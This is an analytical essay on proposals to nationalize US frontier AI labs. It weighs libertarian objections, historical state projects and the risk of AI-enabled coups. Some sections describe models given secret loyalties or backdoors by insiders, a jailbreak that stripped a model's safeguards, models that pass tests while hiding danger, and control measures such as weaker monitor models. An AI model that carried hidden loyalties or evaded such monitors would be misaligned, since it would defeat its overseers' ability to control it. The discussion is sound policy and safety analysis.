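Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, makes the broadest case against state ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets find out which ideas work by letting many firms try them, while officials who owned AI systems would have to choose firms, methods and acceptable uses in advance. He notes that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms, so no official would have picked them.

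The argument goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no central office can collect it. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* applies this to AI. It argues that a federal panel would know less and react later than a company, which receives billions of queries and millions of corrections from users and must fix a product that misleads or offends them or lose customers.

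The point about scattered knowledge is stronger for research than for customer service. Suppose five laboratories each try a different method, and each method has an independent 30% chance of producing the next big advance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 83%. A single project could fund all five methods and give each of them more chips, but its managers would have to keep funding approaches they thought were wrong. The success of Chinese laboratories suggests that good methods can make up for a shortage of chips.

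James Erwin of the lobbying group Americans for Tax Reform gives an older example in a 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. In today's money, the federal government spent $1.6 million on Samuel Langley's flying machines, which fell into the Potomac. The Wright brothers spent about $70,000 and flew nine days after Langley gave up in 1903. One case can't show that private inventors usually win. But the Wrights could test their design without anyone's approval, and if The Project absorbed every leading American laboratory and most of the chips, a group with a better idea might have nowhere to test it.

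Hayek's argument has limits here, including one he stated himself. In *The Road to Serfdom* he wrote that a free society must not serve a single purpose, except during war and other temporary disasters. Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to be "more like fighting a war", so on his premises the exception applies, at least while the emergency lasts. Customer feedback also does little about harm to people who aren't customers. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face in July, though it hadn't chosen to use them, and no customer would notice that a spy had copied a model's weights.

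### Agencies and their priorities

Thierer also distrusts how officials would use the power. When a company's success depends on the government, it learns to please officials instead of customers. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to identify the public interest with the companies already in it. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the airlines had captured the agency so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help, and he worked with Congress to do so.

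The board regulated airlines but never owned them, so this evidence counts against ordinary licensing as much as against nationalization. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, which leave officials fewer favours to hand out. The problem would be worse under The Project than it was for airlines, because the government would depend on a single supplier and could not threaten to switch to another.

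Critics' favourite example of a government agency serving its own priorities is the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the plants, laboratories and staff that had produced the atomic bomb. Erwin argues that the commission put weapons ahead of electricity. It tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it, and its hydrogen bomb tests at Bikini Atoll left nearby islands uninhabitable. By the 1970s, he writes, its environmental record had discredited nuclear energy, and the government abolished the commission.

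Erwin is right about the weapons, but his account of the power industry is weaker. He thinks nuclear electricity could have become almost free, although most of its cost comes from building the plants. He credits the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with allowing most of today's plants, but utilities ordered nearly all of them under the old commission. The National Interest (2025) gives a much more favorable account, crediting the 1954 framework, in which private companies worked under the commission's oversight, with keeping the United States ahead in both civilian and military uses.

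The two accounts are consistent if the monopoly years were the bad ones. Even after 1954, though, military priorities shaped the civilian industry. The Navy had developed water-cooled reactors for submarines, and American utilities adopted that type almost everywhere. The armed forces could likewise have made the main design choices before companies inherited The Project's systems.

The Atomic Energy Commission also had to promote nuclear power and judge its safety, until Congress divided those jobs in 1974. The Project would have the same conflict, since one organization would both build superintelligence and decide whether it was safe. The Daily Economy predicts excessive caution, because nobody blames an agency for an invention that never appears. That is a reasonable prediction about a safety regulator, but the commission made the opposite mistake with fallout because its main job was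 making bombs. The Project, in a race with China, would be under the same pressure to hurry.

### Property and the freedom to publish

The moral objection to a takeover is that founders, employees and investors built the laboratories by agreement, and the government would be seizing them because of harm they might do in the future. This objection doesn't depend on how well the government would run them. Cato Institute (2026) finds the clearest legal concerns in Senator Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of the large AI companies, and cites the law professor Ilya Somin. Fair compensation would cover the financial loss, but an owner who didn't want to sell would still lose the company.

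Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that executives who predict their products will devastate people's livelihoods can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. This argument is stronger against the executives than against employees or shareholders who never made the prediction. It also supports taxing AI profits or paying displaced workers better than it supports state ownership. Aschenbrenner's case doesn't depend on it, because he argues from danger rather than fairness.

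Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* avoids most of the property objection by proposing to wait until investors lose faith in the companies, then turn them into public agencies something like the national laboratories. Owners of a failing company might be glad to sell, but The Project would have to begin when the AI laboratories were at their most valuable.

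Critics also argue that state ownership would affect what people can say and read. Thierer expects that if the government held a stake in AI companies, officials would press them to change what their models say. He points out that the administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He also cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over news coverage he disliked. Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organization, warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

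The Project would at first withhold its best systems from the public, so its early effect on speech would fall mainly on researchers. This is awkward for Aschenbrenner. By his account, he gave up close to $1 million in vested equity rather than sign an agreement not to disparage OpenAI, and Dubach reports that he calls himself a "speech deontologist", someone who says what he thinks whatever the consequences. Researchers on The Project would face much tighter rules, with prison as the penalty for leaks.

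He can answer that they would accept the rules voluntarily, as people with security clearances do. But under a "born secret" law for AI methods, a university researcher could commit a crime by publishing her own discovery. This is the libertarians' best case against The Project, because the law would restrict people who never agreed to it.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow during emergencies and afterwards shrink only part of the way back. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that presidents still use, fits this pattern. But Congress let the act's requisition power lapse in 1953 and ended the government's monopoly on reactors a year later. In these cases the government gave up its most intrusive powers within a decade and kept the flexible ones, which are easier to reuse.

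Export controls can restrict people inside the United States. According to Zvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 made Anthropic withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no way to check its customers' citizenship, so it cut off everyone.

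The apparent cause was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had discovered the jailbreak. In his account, reproduced in *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026), officials asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused.

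Two weeks later the government let about 100 named companies and agencies use the models, and OpenAI's new releases faced the same restrictions. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) complained that officials were banning and unbanning products without any process.

Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* treats the order as an example of how one administration's powers pass to the next. The Biden administration had proposed to manage the whole world's access to AI, largely through export controls, to preserve American leadership. The next administration took over the same discretion and used it against an American company. The Cato Institute similarly argues that Trump's share purchases set a precedent Sanders could use for a much larger one, after which people would argue only about who should control the shares and for what purpose. Control of The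 Project would likewise pass to every later president.

The order also threatened the laboratories' income. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained the problem in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). A laboratory recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. No company would build a $100 billion data centre to serve 100 approved customers. If the profitable period lasts six months, a 30-day government review uses up a sixth of it. A review that delayed every laboratory equally would do less damage, because rivals' next models would arrive late too.

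Foreign laboratories wouldn't have to wait. In a column quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen warned that some countries would turn to China if the United States blocked exports of its models. Cowen discloses that he sits on an advisory board at Anthropic. Lockwood's *The National Security Case for Public AI* raises the same problem for proposals to treat AI as a public utility, because an AI company's customers, unlike a power company's, can easily switch to a foreign supplier.

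Higgs also coined the term "regime uncertainty" for investors' loss of trust in the rules. He used it to explain why private investment stayed low in the late 1930s, and The Daily Economy expects the same in AI. So far investors have not pulled out. OpenAI sought its $1.4 trillion valuation three months after the Fable order. Investors may have expected the restrictions to be brief, and a takeover would test their confidence far more.

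### What earlier projects suggest

Aschenbrenner responds to the worry about innovation by arguing that the private sector would later commercialize the technology, as Boeing did when its work on bombers led to the 707. He thinks radar, satellites and rockets also moved from military to civilian use. The government would keep the military uses of superintelligence, and companies inside and outside the national consortium would develop the civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

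Boeing's history is a better argument for defence contracts than for a merger. The company stayed private, competed with other manufacturers for bomber orders, and put about $16 million of its own money into the prototype that led to the 707. Because it was still an independent company with rivals, it could easily return to civilian work. Before the Project could do the same, it would have to break up a merged organization, and someone would have to decide who received the model weights.

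Other government efforts differed in how much competition they kept.

| Effort | Who did the work | Competing approaches | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Scientists and private contractors under Army control | Three ways to enrich uranium, plus plutonium; two bomb designs | Government monopoly until 1954 |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Contractors in government plants, joined by private utilities after 1954 | Several reactor types, but the Navy's won | Congress split it up in 1974 |
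| Apollo | NASA and private contractors | One route to the Moon, chosen in 1962 | Moon landings ended in 1972 |
| Operation Warp Speed | Rival drug companies | Several vaccines of three types | Companies kept and sold their vaccines |

The Manhattan Project is the strongest example in favor of state direction because its managers imitated competition. They didn't know which way of making bomb fuel would work, so they paid for several at once. When one design for a plutonium bomb failed in 1944, Los Alamos reorganized around another. This approach requires a great deal of money and managers who admit what they don't know.

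Apollo fits Hayek's argument better. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, had to go over his superiors' heads in writing to promote the idea of sending a small lander down from a ship in lunar orbit. Senior engineers had dismissed the idea, but NASA eventually adopted it. A central organization can use knowledge from its lower ranks, but in this case that depended on one engineer's persistence.

Operation Warp Speed, which Aschenbrenner has used as a model for The Project, is the most useful comparison for AI. The government paid for development and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and regulators authorized two by the end of 2020. Merck and Sanofi, two of the world's largest vaccine makers, had no vaccine ready by then. If officials had backed only those two companies, the country would have ended the year without a vaccine. The programme succeeded by paying rival companies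 to compete, and merging the AI laboratories would end that competition.

All three successful projects also had goals that anyone could check. The bomb exploded, the astronauts landed, and the vaccines passed their trials. The Project would have no comparable test of whether a superintelligent system was safe to use, so its managers could back a bad approach for longer before noticing.

Supporters of public AI often cite federal research as a source of innovation, and the internet is one of their best examples. Erwin argues that the Defense Department delayed the internet by as much as 17 years by limiting its early network, ARPANET, to its own research partners. He counts from the start of work in 1966 to the switch to a common protocol in 1983. But the department also paid to develop that protocol, so the case shows that the government was good at inventing the technology but bad at sharing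 it. The Project would need to do both well for its civilian benefits to reach the public.

### A weapon or a general-purpose tool

Most classical liberals already accept that the state should have a monopoly on force. Aschenbrenner appeals to this principle when he calls a government with the biggest guns an "enormous civilizational achievement", because it let courts replace private wars. The Daily Economy, though hostile to regulation, accepts the principle where someone is demonstrably using AI as a weapon of war. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether advanced AI is the kind of thing this monopoly should cover.

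In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, compares AI to a weapon. He notes that Amodei himself has written that the most powerful systems may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aeroplanes or cars. Sacks told The Hugh Hewitt Show that the nuclear analogy is "highly overstretched" because AI is primarily a consumer technology.

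Sacks opposes nationalization, but he also blames the executives' warnings for making the idea attractive, Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. A company that compares its product to a bomb should expect that officials might treat it like a bomb maker. This explains some of the politics, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. The government has also encouraged the comparison. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025, as Gibbons (2026) recalls in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

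An important weakness of the nuclear analogy is that a warhead has one purpose, while a model's effects depend on what its users ask for. Gibbons cites two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to releasing a powerful model for anyone to use. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, agrees that the comparison with fission breaks down quickly, though he thinks institutions descended from the Manhattan Project could still help with AI.

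The Fable dispute shows that the political argument about ownership depends partly on an engineering question, whether a company can keep those uses apart. According to Sacks, Fable was the commercial name for Mythos-class models released with safeguards. If the safeguards hold, the government can treat Mythos as a weapon and leave Fable to the market, but if a simple trick removes them, the two are the same product. Anthropic says no company can yet prevent every jailbreak.

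Even if superintelligence is a weapon, it doesn't follow that the state should own the companies that make it. The state has a monopoly on the use of force, but private companies make its rifles, missiles and fighter aircraft. A libertarian could accept strict export rules and government-only sales of the military version and still oppose The Project. To justify state ownership, Aschenbrenner has to show that superintelligence is like a nuclear warhead, too dangerous for even its maker to possess. He tries to show this by claiming that a chief executive could use it to overthrow the government.

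### Open weights and the split among libertarians

Libertarians disagree about how much control they should accept to avoid a takeover. In a March 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen writes that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts any administration with it. But he expects a government that feels it has no say to "lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants permanent interference that does some good for safety and makes officials feel in control without giving them too much actual control. His forecast is close to Aschenbrenner's, but he uses it to argue for a smaller government role.

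Thierer would refuse even the public shares and profit-sharing deals that some of the companies have discussed. The Daily Economy would go further and have Congress block state AI laws without giving federal agencies any new powers. Since March, officials have forced a leading model off the market without owning any part of the company, which is consistent with Thierer's distrust of partial control. But they have stopped well short of a takeover, which Cowen hopes limited interference can prevent.

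Open-weight models are the most radical alternative to government control, because no company or agency can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, whereas Fable's customers lost access to it overnight. Open weights would also protect the public against a monopoly by the government or a company. Cowen and the economist Daron Acemoglu discussed whether they remove the worry about centralization in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026).

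In a footnote, Aschenbrenner rejects the alternative of publishing everything. He argues that it would give the Chinese government free access to American superintelligence and give terrorists and rogue states weapons of mass destruction. He compares it to abolishing government, which he thinks is more likely to produce tyranny than freedom. He would accept open models that lag "a couple years" behind, so that the benefits spread. Libertarians who accept the state's monopoly on force have trouble answering him, since a published model can't be withdrawn if it turns out to be a weapon. Those who see AI as a general-purpose tool can reply that restricting publication causes a real loss of freedom to prevent a danger that is still hypothetical.

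Open models have made the argument harder for both sides since 2024. They now trail the best closed models by only months, and many of the strongest are Chinese. If the US government seized every American laboratory, it would leave ordinary users with models from a country it was trying to beat. It also could not keep recent capabilities secret because, as Dubach points out, anyone can copy weights, whereas states could control the uranium and plutonium that bombs require. But a short lag protects the public less if AI begins to automate its own development, since a few months of secret research could then produce years of progress.

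## Deciding who commands the project and what restrains them

Libertarians fear what a government would do with superintelligence, but Aschenbrenner is more afraid of what a company's chief executive could do with it. He finds it quite plausible that a chief executive whose laboratory developed superintelligence could overthrow the US government.

### The case for a public chain of command

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that democracies long ago put their armed forces under elected governments. He therefore thinks that leaving it with private companies, rather than creating The Project, would be the radical choice. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal, or a nonprofit's board deciding to seize it. He also worries that the laboratories have so few internal controls that an unvetted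 employee could go rogue without anyone noticing.

In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the podcast interview of June 2024, Patel objected that private owners already control dangerous things. He said the owner of a modern fertilizer factory could have blown up ancient Rome, but cooperation and market incentives maintain a balance of power among such owners. Aschenbrenner replied that a fertilizer maker can't overthrow the US government, and that destructive technology would advance too fast for the situation to stabilize by itself. He expects only two or three companies to afford the largest clusters, and thinks one with a six-month lead might hold that power alone.

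Aschenbrenner calls his argument for the government "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted inherited institutions more than newly designed ones. The US military could already kill nearly every civilian in the country or seize power. What has prevented this for more than 200 years is constitutions, courts, elections and norms, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. The AI labs' governance, he writes, collapsed the first time it was tested.

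He doesn't name the case, but he presumably means OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were on their way out. The episode supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a new corporate charter can fail under pressure. But it tested only one charter, an unusual one, and the board lost because employees refused to work for it. That threat would have carried much less weight if AI systems had been doing the research. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point in a footnote, saying a chief executive's coup wouldn't need the employees' cooperation because AI would already have replaced most of them.

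The interview also suggests that rivalry with other states matters more to Aschenbrenner's conclusion, and the danger from chief executives less, than the passage on coups implies. Patel asked whether he would still want a national project if there were no China and other rivals, such as Iran and North Korea, were not close behind. Aschenbrenner said Russia and other states would still be a threat, but agreed that if AGI had arrived in 2005, when American power was unrivalled, there would have been more room for a smaller government role. Yet a chief executive able to overthrow the government would have been just as dangerous in 2005.

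### Why a president needs cooperation

Patel replied that the same systems would let a president seize power. He named Donald Trump as the most likely president in 2025 and said he would be very worried if either Trump or a chief executive had a one-year lead. If progress turned out slower, he would prefer private companies. Aschenbrenner had anticipated the objection in the essays, writing that the government will be needed "regardless of the Administration". That commits him to the view that American institutions could restrain any president who commanded superintelligence, including one who wanted to escape them.

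His claim that the military could seize power "if it wanted to" leaves out the main reason it hasn't. The US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, and a coup would need many of them to support it or at least go along with it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this dependence on people restrains a government. Soldiers and police can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow a government, or stand aside while others do, if it does too much harm to the people they come from. Automation weakens both restraints, and AI surveillance could let a state break up protests before they put any pressure on it.

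*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to dictators, who could stop depending on other people if AI systems that obeyed them ran the key functions of the state. The Burkean argument is therefore weakest for the period Aschenbrenner most needs it to cover. The institutions he trusts have held for two centuries while people carried out every order. He expects AI to take over much of that work within a few years, so their record is weak evidence of how well they would hold then.

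Elected leaders control nuclear weapons, his main precedent, but the safeguards protect the country much better against a rogue employee than against a rogue president. A US president can order a launch without the consent of Congress or the cabinet. Lower down, two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, a rule meant to prevent an unauthorized launch.

The precedent is also limited because a ruler can't govern with nuclear weapons. When Patel argued that armed citizens would make a takeover hard, as guerrillas did for American forces in Vietnam and Afghanistan, Aschenbrenner answered that the government could simply use nuclear weapons on the whole country. But that would leave no country to rule. A reader commenting under *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* argued that nobody can use nuclear weapons to build the world they want, whereas an obedient superintelligence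 could build it for its owner. To govern against the public's will, a president needs police, clerks and soldiers, and superintelligence might do the work of all three.

### Counting the refusals

Suppose a president orders the arrest of members of Congress before they can vote to remove him. He needs many people to cooperate if troops carry out the order, and far fewer if AI systems do.

| Step | People who could refuse today | Who could refuse if AI systems did the work |
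|---|---|---|
| Drafting the order | Defence secretary, senior officials, lawyers | Perhaps the defence secretary |
| Passing it down | Commanders at about eight levels, from a four-star general to a squad leader | Whoever authorizes the system, and the model itself |
| Planning the operation | Staff officers, intelligence analysts | The model |
| Making the arrests | Hundreds of soldiers | The model |
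| Holding the prisoners | Drivers, guards, clerks | The model, and any human guards |
| Afterwards | Judges, reporters, officials who leak | The same people, with fewer witnesses to tell them what happened |

If an order must pass through ten people and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing, it has about an 11% chance of getting through without a refusal. With only two people, the chance is 64%. Real refusals aren't independent, since one officer's refusal or obedience may encourage the next to do the same. A president can also replace people who refuse. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it, and the third official in line carried out the order. But refusals can raise the alarm even when they don't stop an order. The two departures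 caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August.

The same AI model appears in almost every row of the table, but it provides only one independent chance of refusal, because thousands of copies running the same weights would probably all refuse the order or all obey it. That could be safer than relying on soldiers, who get frightened, follow their friends and have obeyed many coup leaders. A model that reliably refused would stop the order at every step, but one trained to obey the president would never stop it.

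So people would have to make the important refusals earlier, when engineers decide what the model will do. The secrecy rules Aschenbrenner wants for The Project would make it harder for spies to steal the model, but they would also make it harder for a researcher to find out that someone had changed whom it obeys, or to tell anyone outside.

### How a small group could take control

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. The head of an institution could have AI systems trained to be openly loyal to him. Someone could build in a loyalty that the systems' other users don't know about. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade on a scale its opponents couldn't match.

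A president could most easily use open loyalty, because the armed forces already answer to him and obedience to the commander-in-chief sounds like a normal requirement. A chief executive would be more likely to use exclusive access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next-generation system and gradually turn it to their own purposes, without the many conspirators an ordinary coup requires. A single employee could most easily use secret loyalty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders and cyberattacks among the ways someone might take over an automated military.

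A laboratory's chief executive would have further to go than a president to seize power. He would start without an army and would have to turn his advantage in software into physical force before the government noticed and stopped him. The president would start with the force and the legal authority, and would only have to stop depending on people who might refuse his orders. But voters choose presidents, the press watches them and the constitution limits their time in office, while hardly anyone outside a laboratory can see what its chief executive does with an unreleased model. Which danger is greater depends mostly on whether superintelligence could defeat a modern army by software alone, which nobody knows.

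The government could reduce a laboratory executive's chances of seizing power without merging the laboratories. Aschenbrenner told Patel that only the government would get to build robot armies. The government could enforce that rule against private companies and put inspectors in the laboratories to watch how executives use internal systems. Patel said he could accept something like requiring a company to consult the president's national security adviser before its next training run, as long as several companies kept competing.

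### What each safeguard prevents

No safeguard on offer deals equally well with a rogue executive, a rogue president and a rogue employee.

| Safeguard | Rogue executive | Rogue president | Rogue employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chain of command | Strong | None: it gives him the system | Some, through vetting and monitoring |
| Oversight by Congress | Some, with access to the laboratories | Some, while he needs its money | Little |
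| Several competing developers | Strong if none is far ahead | Some: he must win over or coerce them all | Mixed: more experts to spot tampering, more sites to guard |
| Allied vetoes | Little | Some over war abroad, little at home | Little |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Strong unless he can retrain it | Strong unless he can have it retrained | Strong unless he can tamper with training |

Aschenbrenner knows that his plan needs checks on the government, and he doesn't want the project hidden from Congress and the vice-president, as he says the Manhattan Project was. He is right about Harry Truman, who got a full briefing only after Roosevelt died in April 1945 and he became president. In 1943, as a senator investigating war spending, Truman had asked about one of the project's plants, but the war secretary persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman's predecessor as vice-president, Henry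 Wallace, however, had belonged to the small group that set policy on the bomb from 1941. A few congressional leaders heard about the bomb in 1944, when the army needed more money. Most members voted to fund a programme that cost about $2 billion without knowing what it was for.

So appropriating money doesn't guarantee oversight. Aschenbrenner proposes Senate confirmation for key officials, which would let senators reject an obvious loyalist. Confirmation would be a weaker restraint once an official took office, because a president can generally dismiss an executive official who refuses an order and appoint a replacement, at least temporarily. Congress would have more influence if it could cut off the money, but the less public money The Project needs, the less Congress can demand in return. Private companies are paying for the clusters so far, and under Harris and Harris's plan investors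 would keep paying for the models.

Merging rival developers into one project would remove the check that competition provides. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that rivals have both the expertise and the motive to expose each other's malpractice, including a hidden loyalty in a model. To keep up, they also have to sell good systems to the public, which leaves everyone else better able to defend themselves. A single project would not need to sell its best model. It would also work more closely with the White House, because the president could give it more attention than he could give each of several projects.

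A single project could copy some of these benefits. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, and Congress could bar the project from lobbying, buying advertising or investing in the media. But Forethought points out that the project or a later government could abandon these policies, whereas a company that stops competing goes out of business. It tentatively concludes that centralization is probably harmful because it concentrates power, but stresses how uncertain this is and describes the work as a rough research note.

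Aschenbrenner answers that two or three companies would not balance each other. He expects them to race, each afraid of letting the others win, and foreign states to steal the technology from all of them. His point about racing is stronger than his point about theft, because security rules could reduce theft without a merger. Competition also protects the public only while the companies have similar capabilities. At the tenfold pace he predicts for automated research, a six-month lead might be too large for the others to close.

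Aschenbrenner sees giving allies a say in the project as a check on American power, because they could refuse to support a war. He cites the wartime Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States each needed the other's consent to use the atomic bomb against anyone else. Britain gave up that veto in 1948. Even a lasting veto of this kind would do little to restrain a president who used AI against his own citizens.

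### Whether a machine can refuse an unlawful order

In the interview, Aschenbrenner proposed to "program AIs to follow the constitution", so that they would refuse unlawful orders as generals must. This is the only safeguard in the table that might stop all three kinds of usurper. It could also make up for some of the refusals that would be lost when AIs replace people who might have disobeyed.

An AI system that refuses unlawful orders would work best against flagrant abuses, such as the arrest of Congress. Many real disputes are less clear. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, government lawyers defended the order, and three of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed with them. A system that refused only plainly unlawful orders would probably have helped Truman run the mills. One that also refused doubtful orders would give an unelected machine a veto over elected officials. A reasonable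 compromise would be for the system to pause and refer a doubtful order to a judge, but a president could object that a war leaves no time for that.

Whoever controls a model's training can also remove its refusals. The Pentagon has already fought Anthropic over limits on how it could use the company's model. If officials ran the laboratory, no outside company could refuse their demands. The president's lawyers might then be able to interpret the system's constitution however they chose.

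Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that would spread this control. Developers would instruct their models not to help with coups and check them for secret loyalties. Armed forces would buy AI systems from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough of these systems to stage a coup. A national project could adopt most of these rules, but the armed forces could not buy from several suppliers if the laboratories were merged into one. The Project could train two or more models under separate teams, as the Manhattan Project pursued several routes to a bomb, though one president would still command all the teams.

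A rogue employee is the easiest of the three to guard against, because everyone above him wants to catch him. Patel asked whether a government project would also have rogue employees, and Aschenbrenner answered that the government has decades of experience with nuclear weapons. Vetting, monitoring and a rule that several people approve every change would help. But private companies could adopt much of this under a government mandate, so the danger from rogue employees adds little to the case for state ownership.

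### Getting the power back

Patel's last argument was that nationalization can't be undone, so the government should wait until it is clear whether an intelligence explosion is happening. Aschenbrenner expects officials to act late, but thinks they should ideally step in a couple of years before the explosion. Starting early would leave time to write the safeguards into law while people still do most of the work and can refuse to do it. It would also give the president control of the laboratories sooner, perhaps before those safeguards exist.

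Neither timetable guarantees that the government would give up control later. Aschenbrenner expects companies to develop civilian uses once the dangerous period has passed, as Boeing did. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* notes that after a fast enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI might hand power back to others, but only by choice. In 1945 the US government still needed private companies, workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Patel asked what anyone outside The Project could offer a government that already had robot factories and technology decades ahead of theirs. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know, and that it would "be rough".

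## Using a lead to make superintelligence safe

Who commands superintelligence matters only if it obeys anyone, and Aschenbrenner doesn't take that for granted. He thinks engineers will need time to make sure they can control each new system, and he wants a long lead over China partly to give them that time. A government could "cash in" some of a long lead by stopping to work on safety, but it would lose a narrow lead if it stopped.

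### How much delay a lead can pay for

Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States might have to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and he contrasts a lead of two years with a lead of two months. He doesn't calculate how the pause would affect each lead, but if the rival kept to its own schedule, the United States would still be 18 months ahead in the first case and four months behind in the second.

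| Lead at the start | After one six-month pause | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| 8 months | 2 months ahead | 10 months behind |
| 4 months | 2 months behind | 14 months behind |
| 2 months | 4 months behind | 16 months behind |

Most recent estimates put China four to eight months behind, so today's lead would pay for one such pause at best.

Even a two-year lead might not be long enough to make superintelligence safe. Aschenbrenner writes that developers will need extremely high confidence in their alignment methods before each order of magnitude of progress, and he expects about five orders of magnitude in the first year of automated research. If each required six months of checking, the pauses would add up to 30 months. He also relies on the same lead to win wars. A country that used 18 months of a two-year lead for safety would have six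 months left, which is probably too little for the kind of victory he has in mind.

The best reason to save the lead for the end, as Aschenbrenner proposes, is that time late in the process could be far more useful than time now. If automated researchers worked on alignment ten times as fast as people do, a six-month pause would yield five years of research at today's pace. This assumes that people can trust what the automated researchers produce.

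Developers could also slow down without stopping by moving computing power from capabilities research to alignment research. If progress slowed in proportion, giving half the chips to alignment would turn a one-year intelligence explosion into a two-year one and use up a year of the lead.

A theft of the weights would wipe out the whole lead overnight, and Aschenbrenner warns that China might then move faster than the United States by taking less care. The United States would still have more chips, and the size of that advantage would limit how long it could pause. Suppose the shortage of chips held China to a quarter of American speed. During a six-month American pause, China would make about six weeks' worth of American progress, and the United States would then need two months at full speed to catch up. If China ran at half speed, it would end the pause three months ahead, and catching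 up would take six months.

### A plan for the first systems

Aschenbrenner is optimistic about the first systems that are somewhat smarter than people. Developers now align models largely by training them to produce answers that people rate highly, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. In his interview with Patel, he hoped that the first automated researchers would still reason in words that people could read, and that developers could have them work on aligning their successors.

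Aschenbrenner thinks this "default plan" has a reasonable chance of mostly working, because models trained by deep learning often do what their developers meant, and crude methods of reading a model's internal activity already work surprisingly well as lie detectors. He also thinks there is a lot of easy research left to do, since by his count only a few dozen people were working seriously on the problem in 2024. He concedes in a footnote that "muddling through" is in some sense a terrible plan, though it may be the only one available.

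His optimism stops at systems vastly smarter than people. He expects their reasoning to become alien, and he worries that test results could look acceptable while a few warning signs pointed to danger. He therefore wants other defences in case alignment fails:

- isolating the computers from outside networks;
- using trusted, weaker models to watch the stronger ones, perhaps with as much computing power as the stronger ones use;
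- removing biology and chemistry from the training data, so that a rogue model would know less about making weapons;
- avoiding the training methods most likely to give a model dangerous goals.

The last defence is already under strain. Aschenbrenner wanted developers to delay training models on the outcomes of long tasks for as long as possible, because a model rewarded only for results may learn long-term goals that nobody intended. Zvi pointed out in 2024 that this conflicts with Aschenbrenner's forecast, which proved correct, that laboratories would turn to reinforcement learning when training data ran short. Not all reinforcement learning uses long tasks, but competition pushes laboratories toward the method Aschenbrenner wanted to delay.

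### What the extra time would be for

Zvi agrees that extra time could turn a substantial number of failures into successes, but objects that Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how developers would use it. He calls the idea the "buffer theory of alignment" and thinks it works only if time near the end is worth much more than time spent on safety now, and if the extra work is both necessary and sufficient. The buffer therefore helps only if alignment is moderately difficult, since developers would succeed without it if alignment is easy, and a few more months wouldn't be enough if they get only one attempt at a very hard problem.

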